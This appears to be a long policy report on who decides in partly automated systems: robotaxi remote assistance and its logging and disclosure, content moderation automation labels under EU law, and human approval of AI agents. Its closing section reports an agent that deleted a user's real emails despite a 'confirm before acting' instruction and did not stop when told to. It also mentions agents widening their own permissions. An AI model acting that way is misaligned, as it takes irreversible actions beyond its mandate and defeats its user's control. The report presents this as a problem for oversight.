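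That settles whose hours to count, but the label "autonomous" is too coarse for other questions of attribution. If a remote specialist at Aurora advised a truck to take a detour, the segment would still correctly be labeled autonomous, because the ADS was driving. Anyone investigating a crash on the detour would also need Aurora's session record and a way to match it to the truck's log.

The label also gives fleets an incentive to cheat, because they could gain working hours by marking human driving as autonomous. Staff who approve segments in batches might not notice mistakes. The best protection would be to take the label directly from the ADS's record of when it was engaged.

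### Making the record hard to change

A legal duty to keep logs does little good if the equipment lets people falsify them, and fraud is a real concern with truck logs. *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US trucking regulator revoked 133 models of electronic logging device, the most it had ever removed at one time. The American Trucking Associations, an industry body, responded that the approval process for devices needs rethinking.

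One common way to make changes detectable is to chain the entries together with a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The fingerprint of each entry also depends on the one before it:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and H is the hash function. If someone later changed agent 417's answer from "Slow" to "Stop", that entry's fingerprint would no longer match, and neither would any that followed. The company could still recalculate the whole chain, so it would need to deposit the latest fingerprint with an outsider regularly, perhaps every hour. The outsider would learn nothing about the contents but could later confirm that nobody had rewritten them.

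The security measures described in the seven companies' letters, such as encryption and multi-factor authentication, mostly keep intruders out and help to prove which employee was logged in. They do little to reassure a regulator who suspects that the company itself has altered a record, and none of the letters mentions a safeguard against that. Even chaining would not stop a company from recording something false in the first place, so it helps to have separate records from the car and the workstation that an investigator can compare.

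### How long to keep it, and who may see it

Retention periods should reflect how long problems take to discover. A crash is obvious immediately, but a school district may need weeks to review its bus cameras, and an injured person may take years to sue. Under a six-month minimum like the EU's, a company could have deleted the record of the Austin request in July 2026 if nobody had yet complained. California's three-year period would be much safer, but it applies only after a crash. May Mobility permanently deletes logs when their retention periods end, and Motional follows its own retention policy, but neither company stated the length in its letter.

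Access to the record is as important as its contents. Waymo told Markey that "granular incident-level logs" are confidential business information and that it would not include them in a letter that might become public. This is a fair reason not to publish the logs, since they could reveal how the company's software works, but a much weaker reason to deny a safety investigator confidential access.

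German law goes further and lets people with a legal claim arising from a crash obtain the relevant data from the vehicle's keeper. California requires a commercially available tool for reading the recorder, so investigators do not have to rely on the company's own extract.

### Workers and passengers

The fields that make attribution possible can also be used for surveillance, especially when a log ties every answer to a named worker and records the time taken in tenths of a second. May Mobility queries its database for each agent's performance and dismisses agents whose errors persist or are severe enough. Some monitoring is reasonable in a job that affects road safety. But agents who fear that every slow reply will count against them may answer too quickly, or avoid the option "Can't tell" when it is the honest answer, so the log can change the behaviour it records.

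A company can reduce this risk by logging an ID number and storing the worker's name elsewhere, to be released only when an incident requires it. Aurora's user identification could work this way, though Aurora does not say who can look up the name. Saving screen images for each request, instead of filming the whole shift, would also record less of the worker's day while keeping the evidence that matters. The company would have to keep the images long enough to investigate late complaints.

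Passengers have different interests because the car's record shows where they went and when, and its cameras may show them inside. Most disputes about a remote assistant's answer concern the road, so investigators seldom need the cabin footage. Motional's agents work without it, and Zoox keeps riders' personal information from its staff.

Tesla says its vehicle data stays inaccessible unless there is a safety-critical event, the user consents or the law requires access. That is a sensible default, but much depends on what counts as safety-critical. A car passing a school bus without touching anyone might not qualify, and the images that could explain why the car moved might stay inaccessible until a regulator demanded them.

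California DMV's draft testing rules don't protect everyone in the record equally. They define personal information as data that is unnecessary for the vehicle's safe operation and that someone could reasonably link to its owner or passengers. That definition does not cover the remote worker whose answers are logged, or a roadworker holding a sign.

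## How often do people intervene, and what do companies disclose?

The American public does not know how often remote staff help driverless cars. Senator Markey asked seven companies in February 2026, and his office reported that all of them refused to answer. They almost certainly could have answered, since they all log remote assistance. Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to decide how many agents it needs.

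The missing figure is the intervention rate, or how often people give input per mile, trip, hour, task or decision. It would show how much a fleet relies on people, but not who made any particular decision. There are several ways to count interventions, and they can give very different impressions of the same cars.

### Five measures of one fleet

In one day, a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars makes 10,000 trips, totaling 100,000 miles and 10,000 hours of driving. The cars send 20,000 requests for help, but the ADS resolves 16,000 of them before anyone replies. Agents answer the other 4,000, spending 30 seconds on each, and 1,000 of those answers change what the car does. Twenty agents are on duty while the cars are running.

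| Measure | Result | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | One every 5 miles, or 2 per trip | Includes precautions and questions the car settles alone |
| Answered requests | One every 25 miles, or 0.4 per trip | Falls when agents reply more slowly |
| Plan-changing answers | One every 100 miles, or 0.1 per trip | Depends on what the company thinks the car would otherwise have done |
| Share of driving time with an agent's attention | 0.33% | A one-word answer can matter more than a long session |
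| Vehicles per worker | 50 | Rises if the company overworks its agents or counts parked cars |

The company could truthfully advertise that its cars drive without human attention more than 99% of the time, while a critic could point out that they send a request for help twice on an average trip.

The number of answered requests is an especially odd measure of autonomy. A car keeps working on the problem while it waits for help, so slower agents give it more time to find the answer itself. If this company halved its staff, more requests would probably lapse before an agent answered, and the cars would appear more autonomous even though the software had not improved.

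Counting the answers that change what the car does comes closest to attributing decisions, because it applies the but-for test to every answer. The right comparison is with what the car would have done without a reply. Suppose a car at a dark traffic signal plans to cross but waits for confirmation. An agent who answers "go" doesn't change the plan, but the car would have kept waiting without that answer. A company that compared answers only with the car's proposed plan would miss this influence.

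The rate also depends on whether requests are counted per mile or per trip. If the imaginary fleet added 100,000 freeway miles a day without a single request, its rate per mile would halve, even though its cars needed as much help as before in the city. A rate that covered only passenger trips would leave out requests from empty cars, such as the one that passed the school bus in Austin. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, and that its cars now drive nearly half their miles there without a passenger.

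Averages can hide surges, and an annual rate for Waymo's whole fleet would barely reflect the evening of the San Francisco power cut in December 2025. Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more during the power cut, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for legislators. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes.

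### What Markey asked, and what he learned

In his letter to each company, Markey asked 14 questions. One well-chosen question covered both how often remote assistance sessions occur, for example per mile or per trip, and what proportion of them lead to human input that alters the vehicle's driving plan.

Most replies on this point were short. Aurora wrote that the frequency "varies". Nuro wrote that its system handles the vast majority of driving scenarios independently, and Zoox explained how its requests work but gave no number. Markey's office asked follow-up questions and still received no frequencies.

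Tesla does not mention the question in its letter, although it writes later in the letter that answering some of Markey's inquiries would expose trade secrets. It also omits the question about crashes in which remote assistance played a part. By the date of the letter, 26 March 2026, Tesla's remote operators had driven one car into a fence and another into a barricade. Tesla withheld its descriptions of such crashes from NHTSA's public data until May.

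Motional came closest to answering. It told Markey that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual static obstacles, and that better lane changing and avoidance had since reduced that share to about 6%. These figures are useful evidence of which situations are difficult for the cars, but they don't show how often remote interactions occurred, because Motional didn't disclose the totals.

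Suppose Motional had 100 interactions in 2022, of which 90 concerned static obstacles. If the other kinds still number 10, the total has fallen to about 11. If the total is still 100, the other kinds have risen from 10 to 94. The total could even have risen to 1,500, with obstacles still causing 90. Motional's explanation makes this unlikely, but the percentages alone do not rule it out. Calculating a rate would also require the distance the fleet drove each year.

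### Are the reasons for secrecy good ones?

Waymo argues that the figures are trade secrets that would give competitors insight into its engineering progress and growth plans. That is plausible for its detailed records, because a breakdown by city and hour could show where its cars perform poorly and how quickly they are improving. The argument is much weaker for a single national figure published once a year.

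Some of this secrecy protects little. In its letter, Waymo lists operator-to-vehicle ratios among the information too confidential to share, but it also gives the number of agents on duty and the size of its fleet, which work out to roughly 43 vehicles per agent on duty.

Nuro adds that a detailed public response could create security vulnerabilities. A request rate seems unlikely to help an attacker, though details of how staff connect to the cars could. Several companies offered to continue the discussion with Markey's office, and Aurora proposed a briefing that would protect its proprietary information. These talks could satisfy a senator or a regulator, but passengers and other road users would learn nothing from them.

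May Mobility argues more persuasively that companies have no standard way to measure these sessions, so their figures aren't comparable and could mislead. The imaginary fleet supports this, since one company might report a request every 5 miles while a company with an identical fleet might report an intervention every 100 miles. But the problem would largely disappear if each company published its definition alongside its number. Even without a common standard, a company could show whether its own rate was rising or falling.

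Waymo also objects that the raw number of requests is "not material to understanding the performance of the ADS", because the software resolves the vast majority before an agent replies. This is a fair criticism of raw counts, but Markey had also asked what share of sessions altered the driving plan. That figure would have addressed the objection, and Waymo withheld it too.

Waymo's position is also hard to reconcile with the rest of its letter. In the same answer, it says that improvements to the ADS have materially reduced requests per mile, which treats the rate as a sign of progress. If the rate is such a weak indicator of performance, it is unclear what a rival would gain from it. Waymo could reply that rivals would know how to interpret the rate and the public would not, but that would be a reason to publish it with an explanation.

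Frequency matters for safety because the more often people assist, the more chances they have to give a wrong answer. Suppose agents answer one request every 25 miles and get one answer in 10,000 wrong. Over 4 million miles, roughly what Waymo's fleet drove each week in early 2026, they would give 160,000 answers, 16 of them wrong. If they answered one request every 250 miles, fewer than two would be wrong. These rates are invented, and the ADS would reject many wrong answers before they did any harm. But estimating the risk from remote assistance requires knowing how often it happens.

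A fleet whose cars ask for help whenever they are slightly unsure could be safer than one whose cars rarely ask, so a high rate does not prove that a fleet is dangerous. The rate is most informative alongside the share of answers that were wrong and the number of incidents in which a car should have asked but did not.

### A ceiling on Waymo's human help

Waymo would not disclose its intervention rate, but the staffing figures in its letter set an upper limit on the attention its agents can give. In February 2026, it had about 70 agents on duty around the clock, while each week its cars drove more than 4 million miles and provided more than 400,000 paid trips.

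- 70 agents × 168 hours = 11,760 agent-hours a week, or about 42.3 million seconds
- 42.3 million seconds ÷ 4 million miles = about 10.6 seconds per mile
- 42.3 million seconds ÷ 400,000 trips = about 106 seconds per trip

The true figures must be lower because agents spend some of their time waiting for requests, and the most experienced ones have other duties. The calculation rules out the possibility that a person is secretly driving each car or watching it continuously. An average trip accounts for about 10 miles, including empty driving between passengers, so even 106 seconds would cover only a small part of that driving.

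We can't infer from this limit on human attention how many requests the cars send. A request that the ADS resolves by itself may take no agent time, and an easy question may take only a few seconds. If agents were busy half the time and spent 10 seconds on each answer, they would answer a request about every 2 miles. If they were busy a fifth of the time and spent 30 seconds, they would answer one about every 14 miles. Both are possible with 70 agents. If the software also resolved nine requests in ten before anyone replied, the cars would send ten times as many requests as agents answered.

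CNBC reported in 2023 that cars from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had a remote assistance session every four to five miles and were in a session 2 to 4% of the time. Cruise has since stopped carrying passengers. For comparison, if each of Waymo's 70 agents helped one car, at most about 2.3% of its 3,000 vehicles could get help at once. The percentage would be higher if it counted only cars on the road, since some are always charging or parked.

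Waymo's ceiling overlaps with Cruise's range, so we can't conclude from it that Waymo's cars needed less help in 2026 than Cruise's did in 2023. Waymo's cars may well have needed much less, because no team is busy every second. The two measures also differ slightly, since a Cruise session could have included time when the car was waiting and no one was working on its request.

The February figures are already out of date. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the fleet at 4,488 vehicles in November, about 50% more than in February. If Waymo still had 70 agents on duty, each would cover about 64 vehicles. That could mean the software had improved or the agents had less time for each request. Readers can't tell which from the ratio alone, so companies would also need to disclose how long cars wait for an answer.

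Zoox seems to take this problem seriously. It monitors in real time how busy its remote staff are, and if necessary it calls in more of them, moves sessions to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. Publishing how often it takes these steps would be a good way to show whether staffing has kept up with demand.

### Waymo's staff in the Philippines

Waymo is the only one of the seven companies that uses remote staff abroad, according to Markey's office. About half of its agents are in the Philippines, where vendor companies oversee them under Waymo's supervision. Waymo requires these agents to have upper-intermediate English, and says it trains them in local road rules and retrains them every six months.

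Besides the added delay, Markey's office objects that none of these agents has to pass a US driving test and that foreign law may weaken the protection of data. California's rules require remote staff to have a valid licence, but the DMV has confirmed that a foreign one counts, according to the California Assembly. Even companies with only domestic staff don't always require a licence. Motional employs a few agents whose physical disabilities prevent them from getting one.

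The best-documented wrong answer, in the Austin school bus incident, came from an agent in Michigan, so it does not support the case against overseas staff. Markey's office asks whether that agent had a US licence, but Waymo's policy of accepting Philippine licences applies to its overseas staff. A single incident cannot show that US and overseas agents are equally accurate. Waymo already scores its agents on correctness, so it could publish error rates for each location, comparing agents who answer the same kinds of question.

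It would also help to know how many of the answers come from abroad. Half of the workforce may give much more or less than half of the answers, depending on their shifts and tasks. The use of vendors also matters for attribution, since a vendor's supervisors and targets could influence how an agent responds.

### What regulators collect

Regulators collect a lot of data on driverless cars, but most of it is about crashes and cars that get stuck. The table compares three sets of existing rules with a bill Markey introduced in the Senate.

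| Rule or bill | What companies report | What it reveals about remote help |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's standing order | Crashes | Sometimes, whether a remote person was involved |
| California utilities regulator | Stops of two minutes or more that need outside help | How often cars get stuck for a long time |
| California DMV's 2026 rules | Monthly miles and immobilisations | How often a person has to retrieve or drive a car |
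| AV Safety Data Act (bill) | Monthly miles and unplanned stoppages | How often a car stuck in a lane needs help, and how long it waits |

NHTSA's order cannot produce an intervention rate because it does not require companies to report remote help unless a crash follows. The reports are also less useful when companies keep details confidential. Waymo and Zoox told Markey that they do not ask NHTSA to withhold their written accounts of crashes. Tesla made such requests until May 2026, so the public waited about ten months for its account of the fence crash.

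California used to require test fleets to report disengagements, times when someone or something turned off the autonomous mode because of a failure or for safety. The new rules abolish these reports. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the reports included precautionary and routine interventions and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". This resembles Waymo's argument about raw request counts. Ending the reports loses little information about remote assistance, though, because the ADS stays on while an assistant gives advice.

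In their place, companies must report immobilisations every month. The California DMV requires them to state how long the car was stopped, whether the ADS or remote assistance tried to move it, and how it left the lane. The state defines an immobilisation as a stop in an active lane after which someone has to retrieve the car, or a person at the scene or a remote driver has to drive it. If an assistant suggests a path and the car follows it, the stop does not count, so the reports could show how often remote assistance fails to free a car but not how often it succeeds.

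The reporting form lists "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" among the ways a car might leave the lane, but under the definition, a car that moved on an assistant's advice alone should not be in the report at all. Companies could reasonably interpret this in different ways, and their totals would then not be comparable. The DMV could fix this by requiring every company to include these stops, which would also make the reports much more informative.

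Companies that want to operate commercially must submit 12 months of immobilisation data, according to California DMV's *Order to Adopt*. They must also describe their safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle does not pose an unreasonable risk. Under California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a January draft of the rules, this description must cover what triggers remote assistance, how quickly staff respond, and the average and maximum transmission delay. The draft does not require companies to report how often the cars use remote assistance.

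The U.S. Senate's *AV Safety Data Act* (2026), which Markey introduced five days before he wrote to the companies, would go further. It would require companies to report monthly on every stop in a travel lane after which the car cannot proceed without retrieval, manual intervention or "the assistance of a remote operator". For each stop, they would give the number of seconds until they intervened. They would also report miles by software version, road type and county. NHTSA would publish all the data in a form that let researchers check, for instance, whether a new software release had made cars get stuck more often on city streets.

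Even so, the bill would miss most requests that cars send while moving, and precautionary requests from cars that could have continued alone. The Austin request might not count either, because the car had stopped for the bus as the law required, and it is unclear whether it needed an answer to proceed. Waymo has already told California's utilities regulator that it can be hard to know whether a car needed help, so companies might disagree about which stops to include.

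Later federal efforts have focused on how the cars behave on the road. In July, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was developing new safety requirements for this behavior. A House bill from the same month would set national standards to keep the cars from obstructing emergency services, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

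Regulators could make companies disclose the intervention rate with only a small addition to existing rules. California's DMV already collects each company's monthly mileage, so it could ask for three more totals on the same schedule: requests cars sent, requests agents answered, and answers that changed what the car would have done. NHTSA could also make these totals a condition of future exemptions, since the federal exemption Zoox operates under already includes reporting requirements.

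## When is a content moderation decision a human one?

A moderation decision is a human one when a person had a real chance to choose the outcome and the outcome depended on that choice. A reviewer's click is weak evidence of this, because software may have determined the outcome before the reviewer saw the post. Online platforms in the European Union must label their restrictions by how automated the decisions were, whereas American robotaxi companies don't have to publish anything comparable about remote assistance. But platforms apply the labels so differently that the labels often don't show who decided.

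### From upload to appeal

A hypothetical platform has 50 reviewers, each of whom can judge 400 posts a day. A classifier, software trained to recognise rule-breaking posts, scores every new post from 0 to 1. The system removes posts that score 0.95 or more and leaves up those below 0.60. It queues the rest, about 25,000 a day, for review, starting with the posts likely to reach the most people. The reviewers judge 20,000 of them, and the other 5,000 stay up without review. Users can appeal removals.

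| Post | Score | Likely audience | What happens | What settled the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | Large | Software removes it | Removal threshold |
| B | 0.80 | Large | A reviewer reads it and leaves it up | Reviewer's judgement |
| C | 0.80 | Small | It stays up because nobody reaches it | Queue order and staffing |
| D | 0.55 | Large | It stays up and never enters the queue | Review threshold |

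The software rated posts B and C equally suspicious, but a reviewer decided only what happened to B. Whoever chose the queue order and the number of reviewers effectively decided what happened to C.

Suppose the reviewer correctly recognised B as satire. Even then, their judgement made the difference only because the company had set the removal threshold high enough for the post to reach them. If the threshold had been 0.75, software would have removed B, and no reviewer would have seen it unless the user appealed.

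The company also controls how carefully reviewers can examine each post. A reviewer who judges 400 posts in an eight-hour shift and takes no breaks has 72 seconds for each. To clear the whole queue, the company could raise the target to 500, which leaves about 58 seconds. More posts would get a human decision, but each decision would be closer to being human in name only.

### A removal that began with a person

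According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon in September 2020 that showed police violence and resembled the crest of the national police. The Board reviews moderation decisions by Meta, Facebook's owner. Meta had wrongly added the cartoon to a Media Matching Service bank, a store of images that Meta's systems look for. The digital rights group CDT (2022) thought the bank was probably an in-house database of hashes, digital fingerprints that let software recognise copies. Software then removed the cartoon across the platform, including this user's post.

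The software removed the user's post automatically, but it was applying a person's judgement about the same image, and without that judgement the post would have stayed up. In terms of the five steps, a reviewer answered the question, and the matching system detected the post and removed it. Meta had decided that one reviewer's answer would authorise the removal of every copy.

That rule can cause mistakes even when the reviewer is right. People may share the same image to praise violence or to report on it. Matching on the image alone can't distinguish these uses, and the reviewer who banked the image never judged the other posts.

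The appeals make it harder to blame only the reviewer. The Oversight Board found that 215 users appealed and 98% of them succeeded. Each successful appeal restored only one post, and the cartoon stayed in the bank until the case reached the Board. The reviewer's mistake may explain the first removals, but the later ones also depended on Meta's failure to remove the cartoon from the bank after users began winning their appeals.

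The Board recommended that Meta limit the time between identifying a banked image for re-review and removing it from the bank if it breaks no rule. Meta replied in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* that many of its banking teams already had strict standards for this, but if the team responsible for the cartoon had such standards, they did not work.

### What EU law makes platforms disclose

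Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a platform that restricts a post or account to send the user a statement of reasons. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls this the most developed existing record of individual decisions with contents set by law. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, the legal or contractual ground and the user's options for redress. It must also disclose whether the platform used automated means. It need not include the classifier's score, the threshold or the time a reviewer spent.

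Online platforms also send these statements, without personal data, to a public Transparency Database. The European Commission's *API and Schema* requires two fields on automation. One records whether the platform detected the content automatically ("Yes" or "No"), and the other whether the decision was fully automated, partially automated or not automated.

Separating detection from decision is sensible because software may find a post without determining what happens to it. The middle option, "partially automated", is less helpful because it could describe a reviewer who studied a flagged post for five minutes or one who confirmed the software's verdict in two seconds. A removal like that of the Colombian cartoon would probably be recorded as "Yes" and "fully automated", with no mention of the person who banked the image. Adding a reference to the earlier human decision would fix this.

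The database covers only restrictions, so posts C and D would not appear in it. It therefore can't show how often a threshold or a long queue kept a harmful post online.

Article 15 requires regular public reports that include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of automated moderation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) provides a common template for these reports. The template has rows for measures taken solely by automated means and for measures that involved no automation, but none for mixed cases. Readers could estimate the number of mixed cases by subtracting both figures from the total, if platforms filled in the rows consistently.

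The template makes consistent reporting difficult. One column heading refers to measures taken "after detection with solely automated means", but the column's instructions refer to measures taken "solely using automated means". If software finds a post and a person removes it, the removal fits the heading but not the instructions.

Article 20(6) requires suitably qualified staff to supervise the platform's decisions on appeals, and the platform may not make those decisions solely by automated means. This gives users some protection, but a platform might still comply with the wording if a hurried reviewer confirms the software's decision on the appeal.

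Platforms must report how many complaints led to a reversal. The template breaks this number down by type of restriction, but not by whether software or a person made the original decision. The public therefore can't compare how often appeals overturn automated and human decisions, although platforms could easily add these figures.

### Do the labels match the platforms' own reports?

Two early studies of the DSA Transparency Database together showed that X, Facebook and Instagram described extensive use of solely automated moderation in their own reports but did not label the decisions as fully automated in their database entries. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci's *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) analysed all 353.12 million records that the eight largest social media platforms in the EU submitted in the first 100 days. Kaushal and colleagues' *Automated Transparency* (2024) used a sample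 of 131 million statements from November 2023.

The first reports on the common template, due at the end of February 2026, made the two sources easier to compare. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, checked the reports against 630.27 million database statements from the second half of 2025. The table combines the database labels with two error measures from the platforms' reports. Precision is the share of the software's flags that were correct, and recall is the share of violations that it flagged.

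| Platform | Automation of decisions, according to the database | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | None fully automated | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | None fully automated | 97% | 73% |
| Pinterest | 99% partially automated | 96% | 93% |
| TikTok | 91% fully automated | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | Nearly all not automated | 99.8% | 98.7% |

The labels range from almost entirely manual to almost entirely automatic, and some are hard to believe. X submitted about 218,000 statements on synthetic media, and nearly all of its statements recorded a decision made without automation on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. X's entries also cover only illegal content that others had reported, and leave out the 20.87 million actions that X took on its own initiative under its terms, according to its report. Even an accurate "not automated" label would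 therefore describe only a small part of X's moderation.

Pinterest filed 169 million statements in six months and attributed nearly all the detection to people, who would have had to find about 900,000 items a day. Yet its own report describes very high levels of solely automated moderation. The entries would make more sense if a person had found one image and software had then removed thousands of copies. Meta might similarly avoid the "fully automated" label because it counts a reviewer's earlier decision as human involvement. These are guesses, and Trujillo and colleagues stress that the causes of the mismatches cannot be determined from the data.

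Some decisions are missing from the database. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative against user content that broke its terms, but the researchers found only about 170,000 in the database. They suggest that separate teams or systems may produce the reports and the database entries, which could also explain why X's report is much more complete than its entries.

The error rates are easy to misread too. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100%, rounded to two decimal places, even though its software missed almost half of the violations. This is possible because most posts are harmless. If 100 posts in a million broke the rules, and software caught 52 of them and wrongly flagged two others, it would classify 99.995% of all posts correctly. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for user content and 99.96% for advertisements, a gap so large that the two figures may not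 measure the same thing.

High precision can still mean many mistakes. If TikTok's 97.6% applied to all of its fully automated decisions, about 3.7 million of those 154 million restrictions would have been wrong. None of the three measures shows how often reviewers disagreed with the software, which would be more useful for attribution.

*When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined the database around a major election and found that the earlier weaknesses persisted. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) attributes these weaknesses partly to self-reporting, which lets platforms choose what to reveal, and partly to reporting tools that accept vague answers.

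The database's overall automation rate is therefore a poor guide to how platforms treat people's posts. In early September 2026, the European Commission counted 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days, and classed 43% of the decisions as fully automated. But Google Shopping files the large majority of statements, mostly about product listings, as Maynard points out in *DSA statements of reasons*.

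### When does human involvement count in law?

The DSA mostly requires platforms to disclose automation, while the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts it. With some exceptions, Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can therefore avoid the restriction by putting a person in the process, and courts have had to consider when that person's involvement is real.

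The EU's highest court addressed one version of this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored how likely a person was to repay, and a bank used the score to decide on a loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", as quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. If the court had counted only the bank's final step, companies could have avoided Article 22 of the GDPR by splitting the work between them.

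By the same reasoning, a court might treat a moderation classifier's score as the decision if reviewers almost always follow it. That would extend the ruling, because SCHUFA and the bank were separate organisations, whereas a platform often runs both the classifier and the review. As with Douer and Meyer's measure, a high rate of agreement would not by itself prove that the review was nominal.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal looked more directly at what the people did. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and argued that its staff had been involved in the decisions. In April 2023 the court rejected this argument and found that the human reviews were only a symbolic act, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that there had been no personal contact with the drivers.

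In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority reached an even stronger conclusion about Uber. It found that deactivations for suspected fraud and low customer ratings involved a "complete absence of human intervention" and fined the company €824.99 million, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The conduct ran from 2018 to 2022. Uber is appealing and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, as Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. A policy that provides for human review doesn't show that anyone reviewed a particular driver's case, so records of individual decisions could be decisive.

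Regulators have tried to define real human involvement. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), recommends examining the person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. A moderator who has ten seconds to read a post in an unfamiliar language lacks capacity, even with the authority to reverse the software. The Dutch authority's draft guidance adds that people must overrule the software when a case warrants it, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

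Many moderation decisions probably fall outside Article 22 because their effects are too small. Losing one holiday photo is unlikely to be significant enough, but losing an account that provides someone's income might be. The ICO, the British regulator, advises companies in *What if we use automated decision-making in our content moderation?* to check each stage of their workflow for solely automated decisions with significant effects. This is good advice because having a human review an appeal does not make the original removal a human decision.

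The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to rewrite Article 22 as a set of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. PPC Land reports that, under the proposal, a company could use automation alone even where a person could have made the decision. That might give companies less reason to add reviewers just for show, but it would also weaken the pressure to provide real human review.

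### Do reviewers correct the software or follow it?

In experiments, people have both rejected good machine advice and followed bad advice. In Douer and Meyer's factory-inspection task, students working with an accurate machine overruled it too often, which made their decisions worse. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82% to about 46%.

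Charvi Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, found that having longer to decide also made people less likely to stick to a machine's prediction. None of these experiments involved professional moderators, who judge far more cases in a day and may become either more skilled or more tired. The experiments give reason to suspect that a fast review was nominal, but they cannot show that any particular review was.

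The appeals over the Colombian cartoon are also evidence that human review corrects mistakes. Successful appeals restored about 210 posts that an automated match had removed. The 98% success rate is not typical, since all the appeals concerned the same wrongly banked image, and people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. But it shows that an appeal process can consistently reverse the software's action when the error is clear.

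A harder case involved a video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament. Meta's automated systems flagged it 45 times as a possible incitement to violence. One reviewer decided that it broke the rules, and another that it didn't. Policy and subject specialists then judged that it was allowed, and in 2024 the Oversight Board agreed. The flags led people to review the video but did not determine their answer. The first two reviewers disagreed, which is good evidence that at least one of them did more than follow the flag.

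Compared with reviewers in an ordinary queue, the specialists had relevant expertise and the power to settle the matter. The appeal reviewers in the Colombian case could restore a post, but their decisions did not remove the image from the bank. Human review seems most likely to improve a system when reviewers have enough time and context, can reverse the result, and can get the cause of a mistake fixed. It probably also helps if they form a view before seeing the software's result.

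*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues that companies should continuously assess whether human control is effective, because oversight that nobody checks can fail or even make outcomes worse. A platform could test this by slipping posts that experts have already judged into the ordinary queue, including some the classifier got wrong, and hiding the classifier's verdict from a random half of the reviewers. If reviewers who saw the verdict missed many more of the classifier's mistakes, the classifier would be influencing decisions that the platform labels as human. If both groups missed them equally often, the platform should look at the time, context and training it gives its reviewers.

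## Who decided when a person approves or steers an AI agent?

A person who approves an AI agent's action has decided on it only if they understood what the agent was about to do and could have stopped it. The approver is usually the agent's user, who set the goal and may bear the loss if the action goes wrong, so they have more reason than most content moderators to check carefully. But approval prompts arrive often and interrupt other work, and measurements from 2026 suggest that people accept most of them with little thought.

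### What the person knew and could have stopped

| Form of input | What the person knows | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Initial instruction | The goal, but few of the steps | The whole task, before it starts |
| Standing permission | A kind of action, but not the later cases | Every such action, if they choose "never" |
| Approval of one action | Whatever the prompt shows | That action |
| Takeover of a browser or session | What is on the screen | Anything that happens while they have control |
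| Correction midway | What they happened to notice | The remaining steps |
| Help from the vendor's staff | The worker sees part of the task; the customer may not know of the worker | The worker can change a step; the customer often cannot |

An initial instruction affects everything that follows, but it settles few details. Someone who asks an agent to tidy an inbox may not have chosen any of the deletions. Instructions can also fail to limit what an agent does. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. She had decided in advance that it should not act without confirmation, but the software did not enforce her decision.

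A standing permission is enforceable, but it covers cases the person has not imagined. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python command, which in practice allows almost anything. An agent might also widen its own permissions. By default, agents on the scientific computing platform described in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) must ask before they write outside the user's project folders. This helps prevent agents from widening their permissions because their settings are stored outside those folders.

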